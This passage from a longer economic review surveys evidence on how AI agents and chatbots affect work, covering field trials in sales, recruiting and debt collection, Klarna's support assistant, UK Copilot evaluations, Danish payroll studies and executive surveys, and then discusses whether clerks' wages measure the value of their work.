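*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a newer field trial, compares an AI sales agent with the 59 people who staff live chat on 20 websites selling furniture, beauty products, hotel rooms and holiday rentals. The people keep their usual tools and hours, the agent tells visitors that it is an AI, and the trial counts only visitors who arrive during staffed hours. The standard is set in advance: the agent passes if the trial can rule out a fall in sales of 10 percent or more. If people sold to 5 percent of the visitors they chatted with, the agent would have to be clearly above 4.5 percent. The margin allows for a small loss of sales because the agent is much cheaper. An accounts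 office could set a similar margin for the share of suppliers who have to write twice.

### Job interviews by voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested an AI voice agent in place of human recruiters for telephone job interviews and found that the agent got better results. The experiment took place at a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible for random assignment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants spoke to a human recruiter or to a voice agent that identified itself as an AI, or could choose between them. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide. The agent conducted and recorded its interviews, but human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

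Of the applicants assigned to a person, 8.70 percent received a job offer, compared with 9.73 percent of those assigned to the agent, a rise of 12 percent. They were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. This surprised the firm's recruiters. About 60 percent of them had expected worse interviews from the agent, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

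Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI agent were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to last a month. This suggests that recruiters were not simply too generous when they gave these applicants higher scores, because generous scoring should have led to hires who dropped out sooner. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that these hires were no less productive. They attribute the result to the agent interviewing everyone in much the same way, while human recruiters varied. That consistency should also help in clerical work such as taking down a caller's details for a form.

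Human interviewers still did better in some respects. Five percent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the agent's interviews had technical problems. Applicants found conversations with the agent less natural but were equally satisfied overall. When given a choice, 78 percent picked the agent, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person.

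The agent also moved the delay to a later stage. Among successful applicants for remote interviews, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, probably because recruiters had to review a conversation they hadn't heard. The whole process took 22 days with the agent and 19 with a human interviewer. The agent was not certain to be cheaper. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier, excluding a fixed set-up cost of $10,000. Their calculation doesn't include any extra time recruiters spend reviewing.

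### Debt collection by phone

AI callers did much worse than human callers at collecting overdue loans in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Chinese consumer lender that had used AI callers since 2018. The AI callers sorted each borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, so the study did not test today's voice agents.

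The lender randomly split a sample of larger overdue debts in half. People called one half of the borrowers throughout. AI called the other half for the first four days, and then people took over. After four days, the AI callers had collected 24 percent less than the human callers. The gap narrowed once people took over, but it was still about 1 percent a year later. Borrowers first called by AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

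The lender permanently assigned nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding to AI callers. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, most of which human callers took over within days. The AI callers had recovered nine percentage points less of the overdue amount after a month and five points less after a year.

Human callers rang more often than the AI, but that explains only part of the difference in money collected. On the first answered call, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a person, and less likely to keep the promises they made. Inexperienced human callers and weekend calls also brought in less money at first, but those losses disappeared within days or weeks. A bad first call from a person apparently did less lasting harm than a call from an AI, although no human group in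 the comparison was as ineffective as the AI.

These details matter for office work because clerks also chase late payments. Among very small debts, the long-run gap between AI and human callers was only about two percentage points for borrowers with good credit scores, who may just have needed a reminder. The AI callers did worst with borrowers who needed persuading. After subtracting callers' salaries, Choi and colleagues found no clear long-run difference in profit between AI and human callers on small debts, but human callers remained more profitable when larger debts were given more weight. A firm might sensibly automate the first reminder to a reliable customer and have a clerk call the other customers.

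### Klarna

Companies also publish results from their own operations, usually without a control group. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that began using an assistant built on OpenAI's models for much of its customer chat in 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time support workers (Fortune, 2024).

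In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that the company began hiring freelance support workers and promised that customers could always reach a person. But Klarna also expanded its use of the assistant. By November 2025 it claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 people and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna had brought some people back for difficult cases, but the assistant still handled most of the volume.

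The first claim is at least arithmetically plausible. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives each about 3,300 a month, or roughly 20 an hour. Workers at Taobao, who handled two or three eight-minute chats at once, worked at about the same rate. But the claim does not mean that Klarna needed 700 fewer people. If the assistant took the easiest questions, an average worker would have answered them faster than the average chat, so fewer than 700 people could have done the same work. Some customers may also have asked questions only because an instant reply was available.

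The satisfaction figures have a similar weakness. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with its staff, while complaining customers described generic answers that failed on complicated questions, according to Customer Experience Dive. Both can be true if the assistant handled mostly simple questions, because people who ask how to change a due date are easier to please than people disputing a charge. In that case, equal ratings would be a poor result for the assistant. Randomly assigning some of the simple questions to staff would have allowed a fair comparison.

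Klarna's experience, though uncontrolled, is good evidence that the assistant works at a large scale and that the company kept paying for it after learning its faults. It can't show how much the assistant saved, because the company's growth, changes in its products and the departure of experienced staff all affected the same figures.

### Closing a chat and solving the problem

A company that counts closed chats can record a saving while its customers' problems remain unsolved. Suppose every customer with an unsolved problem comes back and each contact has the same chance *r* of failing. The average problem then takes 1 / (1 − *r*) contacts. At Alibaba, 43 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, which gives 1.75 contacts per problem. If an agent raised that rate by six percentage points, as happened with the upset customers, each problem would take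 1.96 contacts, or 12 percent more. Even if the agent also cut the cost of each contact by 10 percent, the company would spend slightly more per problem.

Chat length is also a poor guide to cost. During the Alibaba trial, workers received their usual payment for each standard chat even if the AI agent finished it alone, so the company saved nothing on those payments. It could save money later by cutting the payment or giving each worker more chats to supervise, but supervising more chats would probably lead to later handovers, which did the most damage.

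Repeat contacts are the best available sign that a problem remains unsolved, but some customers come back only to ask when a refund will arrive, and those who give up are counted as successes. Ratings don't solve this, since only 15 to 17 percent of Alibaba's chats received one. Payment records are a better check for an office that answers suppliers. A clerk can sample closed queries a month later and see whether each invoice was paid correctly.

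## Users' reports, company surveys and payroll records

Most offices can't measure output by counting cases, so an employer that buys an assistant usually asks staff whether it saves them time. Staff tend to say it does, often by 20 minutes a day or more. In Denmark, economists have checked answers like these against official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who used chatbots had no measurable gain in pay or paid hours compared with similar workers who didn't, even if they reported saving more than an hour a day.

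### Three British evaluations of Copilot

In late 2024 the UK government gave Microsoft's Copilot to about 20,000 civil servants. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial. Two departments that took part also published evaluations. DWP (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, compares head-office staff who had Copilot with colleagues who didn't. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) studies a smaller group in more detail.

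| | Government Digital Service | DWP | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 in 12 organisations | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| People who answered | 7,115 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 300 diary keepers |
| What they estimated | Time Copilot saved them per day | Time spent per day on eight routine tasks | Time for each use, with and without Copilot |
| Comparison group | None | Non-users in similar grades and business areas | None for the diaries |
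| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | No daily figure; 12 minutes per email written |

The Government Digital Service used the simplest method, asking users to choose a band for the time they saved, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators used the midpoint of each band, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. About a sixth of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour. In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister called the methodology robust.

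The survey showed that staff liked Copilot, since 82 percent said they would not want to go back to working without it. It was much weaker evidence of how much time they saved, because few people know how long a task would have taken without the tool. The people who answered were also unusually keen. Only 2 percent had not used Copilot at all, while about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, according to the software's logs. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 falls to about nine minutes a day.

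The trial also provides little evidence about clerks. Administrative assistants, the most junior grade, gave only 14 of the 7,115 responses. On average, about 55 percent of staff in the middle grades agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits, compared with about 45 percent of the more junior administrative officers and executive officers.

DWP's comparison group makes its design stronger, but licences went to volunteers and to people nominated by colleagues or managers, and nobody surveyed staff before the trial. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. Users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users before any adjustment, and 11 or 12 minutes less after the evaluators adjusted for grade, gender, age, job and health. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the difference to 19 minutes.

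DWP's explanation is that enthusiasts spend longer on such tasks to begin with, for example because they like to experiment, so users should be compared with equally enthusiastic non-users. That may be right, but the survey asked users about their initial interest after they had been using Copilot for months, and people who came to like it may have remembered being more interested than they were.

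The 19 minutes that DWP presents as a daily saving across eight tasks equals the average of the separate estimates for each task. Those estimates run from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 25 for writing emails and 26 for finding information. If all eight were right, someone who did every task would save 155 minutes, about a third of a 7.4-hour day, but only 30 percent of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour.

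People probably can't say accurately how many minutes a day they spend checking grammar or scheduling meetings, and choosing from time ranges makes the errors larger. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Copilot users spend less time on routine tasks than their colleagues, but poor evidence of how much less. The 26-minute and 19-minute figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of adding a comparison group.

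The Department for Business and Trade used a more careful method. For one week, licence holders recorded each use of Copilot, how long the task took, and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would normally have done the task at all. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time as lost. They reported times in tenths of an hour, so the converted figures in the table are accurate only to about three minutes.

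| Task | Uses recorded | Minutes saved per use, as reported | Minutes saved after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 72 | 42 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 12 | 12 |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 153 | 36 | 12 |
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 90 | 78 |
| Making or editing slides | 81 | 48 | 0 |
| Searching for existing information | 57 | 66 | 42 |
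| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −36 |

The adjustment removed two thirds of the saving on email summaries and all of the saving on slides. Scheduling took longer with Copilot than without it, but DWP's users reported spending 19 fewer minutes a day on scheduling than their colleagues. This is another reason to doubt the DWP estimates for single tasks.

Multiplying the adjusted saving for each type of task by its number of uses, adding the results and dividing by the 300 diaries gives about two hours a week per person, or 24 minutes a day, which is close to the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes. The agreement is only weak support for either figure, because both depend on users' guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken.

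The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without, and scored the results without knowing who had used it. Those with Copilot wrote emails in 7 minutes 30 seconds on average, compared with 7 minutes 43 seconds for the others, and their emails scored higher for quality (4.7 against 3.5 out of 5). They summarised reports better and in under a third of the time. They took longer over data analysis in Excel and did it worse, although users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them 36 minutes each time. With so few people, one slow participant could change any of these averages, but the Excel result suggests that users' estimates can be wrong even about whether the tool helped.

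Users can underestimate savings too. The diaries' adjusted figures showed that using Copilot to write and summarise emails saved each person about 13 minutes a week, while software logs in the randomised Copilot experiment showed a saving of well over an hour. Perhaps people record only the occasions when they deliberately ask Copilot for help, and don't notice that they now open fewer messages.

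None of the three evaluations measured output. The Department for Business and Trade reports that 72 percent of diary keepers were satisfied with Copilot, but it found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. It says productivity gains were not a key aim and that it collected little data on them. Its evidence came mainly from the impressions of six colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement. Six people would hardly notice if a department did 5 percent more work, so the result doesn't show that Copilot had no effect.

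### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, come closest to testing whether such savings show up in payroll records. They worked with Statistics Denmark, which can send a survey to any resident's digital mailbox and match the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including office clerks, customer support workers and accountants. In the latest round, in late 2024, about 25,000 of the 115,000 people invited responded, from 7,000 workplaces. An earlier version of the paper circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

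In workplaces where the employer neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a company chatbot or training, about 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily.

About 70 percent of users in the first kind of workplace said that chatbots saved them time. Fifteen percent said they saved more than an hour per day of use, compared with 19 percent in the second kind. Across all users, 85 percent said they used the saved time for other job tasks, about 30 percent said they spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure.

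To find out whether any of this affected pay, Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. In simplified form, for each worker and month,

log earnings = worker's usual level + change among similar workers + β × (uses chatbots, after November 2022),

where β is the extra change among users since ChatGPT's release. Suppose that a user's monthly pay goes from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner and a similar non-user's from 38,000 to 39,900. The user earns more throughout, but both have had a rise of 5 percent, so β is zero.

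Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users about 4 percent more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT, which means that better-paid people were more likely to take up the tool. Since its release, users' earnings, hours and hourly wages have changed no differently from non-users', and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this with the 1990s debate over whether computers raised the pay of people who used them, which included a sceptical paper on whether pencils had done the same.

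The study could still have missed effects on pay smaller than 2 percent. Someone who saves 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour day frees about 6 percent of it. If employers passed on a third of that as higher pay, earnings would rise by about 2 percent, at the edge of what the study could detect. This explanation fits less well for heavy users who reported saving an hour, more than 13 percent of a day, because they had no detectable gain in pay either.

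Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had the same change in total hours as those that didn't, again to within 2 percent, and hired and lost staff at much the same rates. Estimates for single occupations, including office clerks, are also mostly near zero but much less precise, so they can't rule out a moderate effect on clerks alone.

By December 2024, however, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. The link was strongest for moves into IT support, followed by office clerk jobs, neither of which requires a formal qualification. Chatbots may help newcomers do unfamiliar work, as they helped new support agents in the customer service trial. People who had just changed jobs may also have found chatbots more useful.

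Chatbot users who switched occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often switch for better pay, and the comparison is with all workers, not with switchers who didn't use chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the chatbots contributed.

The records end in December 2024, before agents could do most simple mailbox tasks. The researchers also had company revenue only up to 2022, so they could study pay, hours and jobs but not output. If a firm produced 5 percent more with the same staff on the same pay, they would see no change.

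### What executives report

Executives can see their company's revenue, but they have to judge how much of it is due to AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The main survey ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026).

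The researchers asked the executives how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, revenue and employment. The executives put the gain in output per worker in 2025 at about 1.7 percent in firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1 percent in larger ones. Their answers on revenue and employment imply a much smaller gain in revenue per employee, about 0.6 percent. For 2026, they expected output per worker to rise by about 3 percent, while their answers on revenue and employment implied a gain of 1.6 percent for smaller firms and 2.4 percent for larger ones.

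Baslandze and colleagues describe this as a gap between perceived and measured gains, and think it probably reflects revenue that hasn't arrived yet and quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture. But both numbers come from the same executives, who chose from bands such as an increase of 1 to 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 3 percent. No accounting system records revenue "due to AI". The survey therefore shows that executives are more confident about faster work than about extra sales, possibly because they can see an employee finish a report early, while the firm may have no more customers than before.

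The gains in revenue per employee were most closely associated with developing or improving products and with reaching or serving customers better. Cutting labour costs mattered somewhat in larger firms but was not a reliable source of gains overall. In Anthropic's November 2026 interviews at 58 customers, higher output was also a more common benefit than lower costs. Customers who have kept paying for a product are likely to speak well of it, so the interviews are better evidence of how firms benefit than of how often they do.

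Most firms were still spending little on AI. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee in 2026 and the median large firm $258, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. Spending at that level is unlikely to have large effects on company accounts.

A larger survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 90 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on employment, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, according to ITPro. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people.

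### Clerical posts

Executives expect clerks to bear much of the change. Half of the firms in the American survey said that AI would replace no roles, and 44 percent described roles that it would replace. Baslandze and colleagues sorted these descriptions by occupation. Executives wrote of AI replacing work, relative to enhancing it, most often for office and administrative support, mainly because of tasks such as data entry.

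On average, the executives expected the share of their employees who do routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly in large firms. In a company where a fifth of the staff do such work, that would remove about one clerical job in ten within three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of general office clerks will fall by only 6 percent over a decade.

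The expected loss across all occupations was small. Large firms expected AI to cut their total employment by 0.7 percent in 2026, and small firms expected a slight increase. Scaled up to the whole economy, these answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4 percent, with a margin of error from 260,000 to 740,000. Firms expected to hire more engineers, analysts and other skilled technical staff, mostly at smaller companies. A clerk who loses a job at a large firm would probably have to change employers to get one of these jobs, and might not qualify for it.

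These forecasts come from executives who reported that AI had changed employment in 2025 by only about 0.01 percent. They may have plans they haven't yet carried out, or they may be repeating common expectations about AI. Until someone compares the forecasts with clerical headcounts at the same firms, the survey is stronger evidence of intentions than of job losses.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

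A firm that needs fewer workers can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, so effects on employment may appear first among young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the American researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their 2025 paper had already shown a sharp fall in this group's employment since 2022.

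Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including customer support. The share of young workers did not fall most at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, although it should have if chatbots were replacing beginners. The estimates rule out a difference between these workplaces and others larger than a third of a percentage point.

The largest effect consistent with the data is a drop of 0.33 percentage points in young workers' share of jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43 percent of workplaces did so, which would have lowered the overall share by about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent. On this estimate, employers' encouragement of chatbots explains less than a quarter of the decline and possibly none of it.

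The Danish comparison is a strong objection to blaming AI for the whole decline, but it could miss some of AI's effects. Many people at the other workplaces used chatbots too, which blurs the contrast. Employers might also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause, along with the general state of the economy. They also cite research that disputes the link with AI, including a 2026 paper, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The Danish data end 20 months before the latest American paper appeared, and the tools improved greatly in that time.

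Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared occupations with different exposure to language models and found that earnings rose in highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. They used a version of difference-in-differences that gives the most weight to comparison occupations whose earlier trends resembled those of the exposed ones.

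Average earnings could rise even as openings for beginners fall. An office with four experienced clerks on $30 an hour and a beginner on $20 has an average wage of $28. If the beginner leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 7 percent to $30, though nobody has had a pay rise. Showing that workers benefit from AI therefore requires following the same people over time rather than relying on occupational averages. The Danish researchers did this and found no gain.

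### Where the saved time goes

The Danish study tested several explanations for why the time users report saving doesn't show up in pay or paid hours.

| Possible explanation | What Humlum and Vestergaard checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most people hardly use chatbots | Daily users, people who started by 2023, and people who saved over an hour on days of use | No gain in pay |
| Employers give too little support | Workplaces with encouragement, a company chatbot and training | No change in pay or employment |
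| Pay is too rigid to respond | Teachers, whose pay follows collective agreements, against software developers and marketers, who bargain individually | No systematic difference |
| Non-users were affected too, which hid the effect | The 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings | Steady at about 20% |
| Saved time goes into other work | Users' answers about what they did with the time | 85% moved it to other tasks |
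| Workers overestimate the savings | Whether users thought chatbots had changed their pay | 97.7% said no, which doesn't show whether the savings were real |
| Workers take the gain as easier or more pleasant work | No direct test | Open |

Rigid pay does not easily explain the third row, even in a country with strong unions, because employers were adjusting pay for reasons other than chatbot use. Over two years, the typical spread in earnings changes among similar workers in the sample was about 30 percentage points.

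Humlum and Vestergaard found no rise in pay, either for workers who taught themselves to use a public chatbot or for those whose employer bought the tool and provided the training. This also contradicts economic theory, which predicts a rise for the first group. Workers who become more productive by teaching themselves could take the skill to another firm, so their current employer should have to pay more to keep them. A firm that bought the tool and provided the training should be able to keep more of the gain.

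The favoured explanation is that employers absorb the savings by reorganising work. Between 8 and 18 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, depending on what their employer did. About 35 percent of these tasks involved checking output or making sure that chatbots were used within the rules, and about 26 percent involved fitting chatbots into existing work. Some people who didn't use chatbots also had new work. One in ten teachers who didn't use them had extra work, mostly dealing with students' use of AI.

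Workers who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks. This fits the explanation but can't confirm it, because enthusiastic people may report more of everything. It also doesn't show whether the new tasks are worth doing. Pay and hours look the same whether workers are checking a chatbot's summaries, which may add nothing to a firm's output, or chasing unpaid bills, which brings in money.

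A related idea, which economists call the productivity J-curve, is that the gains will come later. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend time on training, new procedures and mistakes, none of which counts as output, so measured productivity can stall or dip before it rises. If an office of 20 people saves 40 hours a week and uses all of them to reorganise its files so that an assistant can search them, its output doesn't change this year but may rise next year. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow similarly observed that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity figures.

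The large share of integration tasks in Denmark is consistent with the J-curve, but also with a technology that keeps people busy without ever raising productivity. If the J-curve is right, firms that started early should eventually pull ahead. Danish workers who had started using language models by late 2023 showed no gain in pay a year later. This is only slight evidence against the J-curve, because a year is short and pay might lag behind output.

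Simple dilution also accounts for much of the puzzle, even without any delay. Take an invented company with 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are clerks:

| Step | Gain in working time |
|---|---|
| A clerk who uses the tool saves 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour day | 5.9% |
| 60 of the 100 clerks use it | 3.5% of clerks' time |
| Half of the saved time goes into work that adds to output | 1.8% of clerks' time |
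| Clerks are a tenth of the staff | 0.18% of the company's time |

The finance director could not detect a 0.18 percent gain in the accounts, because sales ordinarily vary by far more than that. Every clerk who reported saving 26 minutes could still be right. The calculation also assumes that nobody else loses time, although recipients may spend longer reading longer emails, which would offset some of a clerk's saving. If clerks' colleagues also used the tool, the company's gain would be larger, but the same losses would occur at each step.

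The effect is even smaller in national figures, which combine firms that use AI heavily with firms that don't use it at all. Office and administrative workers make up 11.4 percent of American employment, so under the same assumptions their gains would raise national output per hour by about 0.2 percent, once, and probably over several years. Daron Acemoglu, whom Humlum and Vestergaard cite, forecasts that all uses of AI together will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Others expect far more, and current agents may prove them right, but a gain of either size could go unnoticed for years because the national figure normally changes by more than that between quarters.

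Some savings would not appear in output statistics even if they were large. Statistical agencies usually value government services that nobody buys, such as policy advice, at the cost of providing them. If officials at the Department for Business and Trade write better briefings in less time for the same salaries, the measured value of their work stays the same. Only a cut in the department's budget would change that figure, and the cut would be recorded as lower output.

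## Whether pay shows that the work is worth doing

People often use a clerk's wage to measure what the work is worth, much as statistical agencies value government briefings by their cost. The argument for doing this has four steps.

1. Employers pay people to answer routine email and keep records.
2. An employer won't go on paying more for this work than it adds to the business.
3. The work therefore adds at least as much as it costs.
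4. A model that does the work equally well produces the same value.

Employers' willingness to pay for clerical work is good evidence that it is worth doing. Office and administrative staff make up more than a tenth of American employment, and a company that wasted a tenth of its payroll would have higher costs than a rival that didn't. Some firms certainly waste money, but it is hard to believe that nearly all have made the same mistake for decades. The argument is weaker when people use it to put a figure on the work's value, or to draw conclusions about the output of a whole economy from one employer's accounts.

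### The wage and the last hour of work

The second step relies on the economic theory of the marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more hour of a worker's time. The Richmond Fed explains that in a perfectly competitive labour market, the wage equals the extra revenue the worker brings in. If a clerk's hour brings in $30 and the clerk earns $20, another employer can offer $22 and still make a profit, so employers outbid one another until the gap closes. If the hour brings in only $15, the employer cuts the clerk's hours.

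The theory is about the last hour of work an employer pays for, not the average hour. For example, an imaginary accounts office can hire up to four clerks at $24.36 an hour, the American median for bookkeeping clerks.

| Clerk | What the extra clerk makes possible | Value added per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First | Paying the bills, so that suppliers keep delivering | $90 |
| Second | Checking invoices against orders | $45 |
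| Third | Answering suppliers' queries promptly | $25 |
| Fourth | Tidying old records | $12 |

The company hires three clerks, whose work is worth $160 an hour in total and costs $73.08 in wages. The wage is close to what the third clerk adds, but it is almost no guide to what the other two add. If a model took over the suppliers' queries and answered them equally well, its work would be worth $25 an hour, but the company already had that value and would gain only the wage it no longer paid.

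The wage is also a poor measure of the value of any additional work the model does. If an hour of the model's work costs a few cents, the company will have it tidy old records too, and valuing that work at the wage adds $12 an hour to the estimate. A company that sends twice as many emails because each one costs less has not doubled the value of its email.

Employers also pay for jobs, not individual tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give the example of professionals who file their own travel claims. No occupation consists of managing receipts, and travellers can't easily delegate the task because only they know why they spent the money. When a manager on $75 an hour files receipts or confirms a meeting, that work would be worth far less than $75 an hour if someone else did it. Multiplying the hours professionals spend on email by their wages therefore measures the cost of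 their time, not the value of the email work.

Estimates of savings should value the time saved at the manager's salary only if the manager then does the work that justifies that salary. Anders Humlum, one of the economists behind the Danish payroll study, made a similar point to Fortune. He thinks the important question about time saved on an email is whether the task that replaces it is productive (Ivanova, 2025, *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’*).

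### Employers with power over pay

Real labour markets are not perfectly competitive. Changing jobs takes effort, people prefer some workplaces to others, and some towns have few employers. Economists call an employer's resulting power to pay less than the marginal product monopsony power. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, measure it by the markdown:

markdown = (value the last hour adds − wage) / wage.

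By typical estimates, workers add 15 to 50 percent more value than they are paid. On that basis, a clerk who earns $24.36 an hour adds between $28.01 and $36.54 of value in that hour.

Another approach asks how many workers would leave if a firm cut its pay. The labour supply elasticity, written η, is the percentage change in a firm's workforce for each 1 percent change in its wage. With an elasticity of 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its staff. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, review these estimates and give the pay rule for the simplest case:

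wage = η / (1 + η) × value the last hour adds.

| Elasticity | Wage as a share of what the last hour adds | Value added by an hour that costs $24.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $48.72 |
| 2 | 67% | $36.54 |
| 4 | 80% | $30.45 |
| Infinite (perfect competition) | 100% | $24.36 |

Most estimates of the elasticity of labor supply to a firm lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. Under the standard rule, an elasticity of 2 implies that workers are paid about two-thirds of their marginal product. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, found a similar share in American manufacturing plants, where workers earned about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generated. This is only indirect evidence about offices. Caldwell and colleagues also warn against calculating the markdown from the elasticity alone. A firm with power over pay may still pay the full marginal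 product because of a minimum wage, and it may pay more than the rule implies because it cares about fairness or wants its staff to work hard.

Monopsony strengthens the third step because the wage then understates what the work adds. A mediocre replacement therefore costs the employer more than the wage suggests. Suppose a model does three quarters of a clerk's useful work. If the wage equals the value of the work, the employer saves $24.36 an hour in wages and loses $6.09 worth of work. If the elasticity of labor supply to the employer is 2, the employer saves the same amount but loses $9.14.

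But monopsony makes wage comparisons less informative. A clerk paid $22 an hour by the only large employer in a small town may add as much value as a clerk paid $28 in a city. Azar and Marinescu advise against treating the wage as a direct measure of marginal product, because differences in pay may come from differences in employers' power over wages.

### The same work at different pay

Wages also depend on what else the worker could do. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did when it was written, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. Concert halls had to raise pay to keep musicians from leaving for industries where output per hour was growing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. By the same logic, a clerk's pay can rise for decades while the clerk still answers 48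 emails a day.

Pay differences between countries are larger. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared workers in the United States with workers of the same origin, schooling and experience who had stayed in their home countries. Those in the United States typically earned several times as much, after adjusting for differences in prices. Some of the gap may exist because people who migrate differ from those who stay, but it is too large for that to be the main explanation.

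Pay can also fail to reflect the value of work when no one moves, as in customer support. Most of the workers who tested the early support assistant lived in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses. Solving a software problem is worth as much to the American customer whether the worker earns a Philippine wage or an American one.

The competitive theory can accommodate this. Where clerks are expensive, employers drop the least valuable messages, so the last hour worked still adds about as much value as the wage. But the wage is then the minimum an hour of work must add to be worth paying a person for in that country. If courtesy calls to suppliers add $10 an hour for the employer, they are worth making where clerks earn $4 an hour but not where they earn $24, though the suppliers benefit equally in both places.

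### Pay and scarce expertise

Pay can also change even if the work stays just as useful, because it depends on how many people could do it. Autor and Thompson compared two clerical occupations over the decades in which computers took over much of their routine work.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly the easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly the harder ones, such as checking prices against a government minimum |
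| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number nearly tripled. To explain this, Autor and Thompson argue that each worker must be able to do every task left in the job. Removing the easy tasks from accounting left work that fewer people could do, so pay rose. Removing the hard tasks from inventory work meant that many more people could do it, so pay fell.

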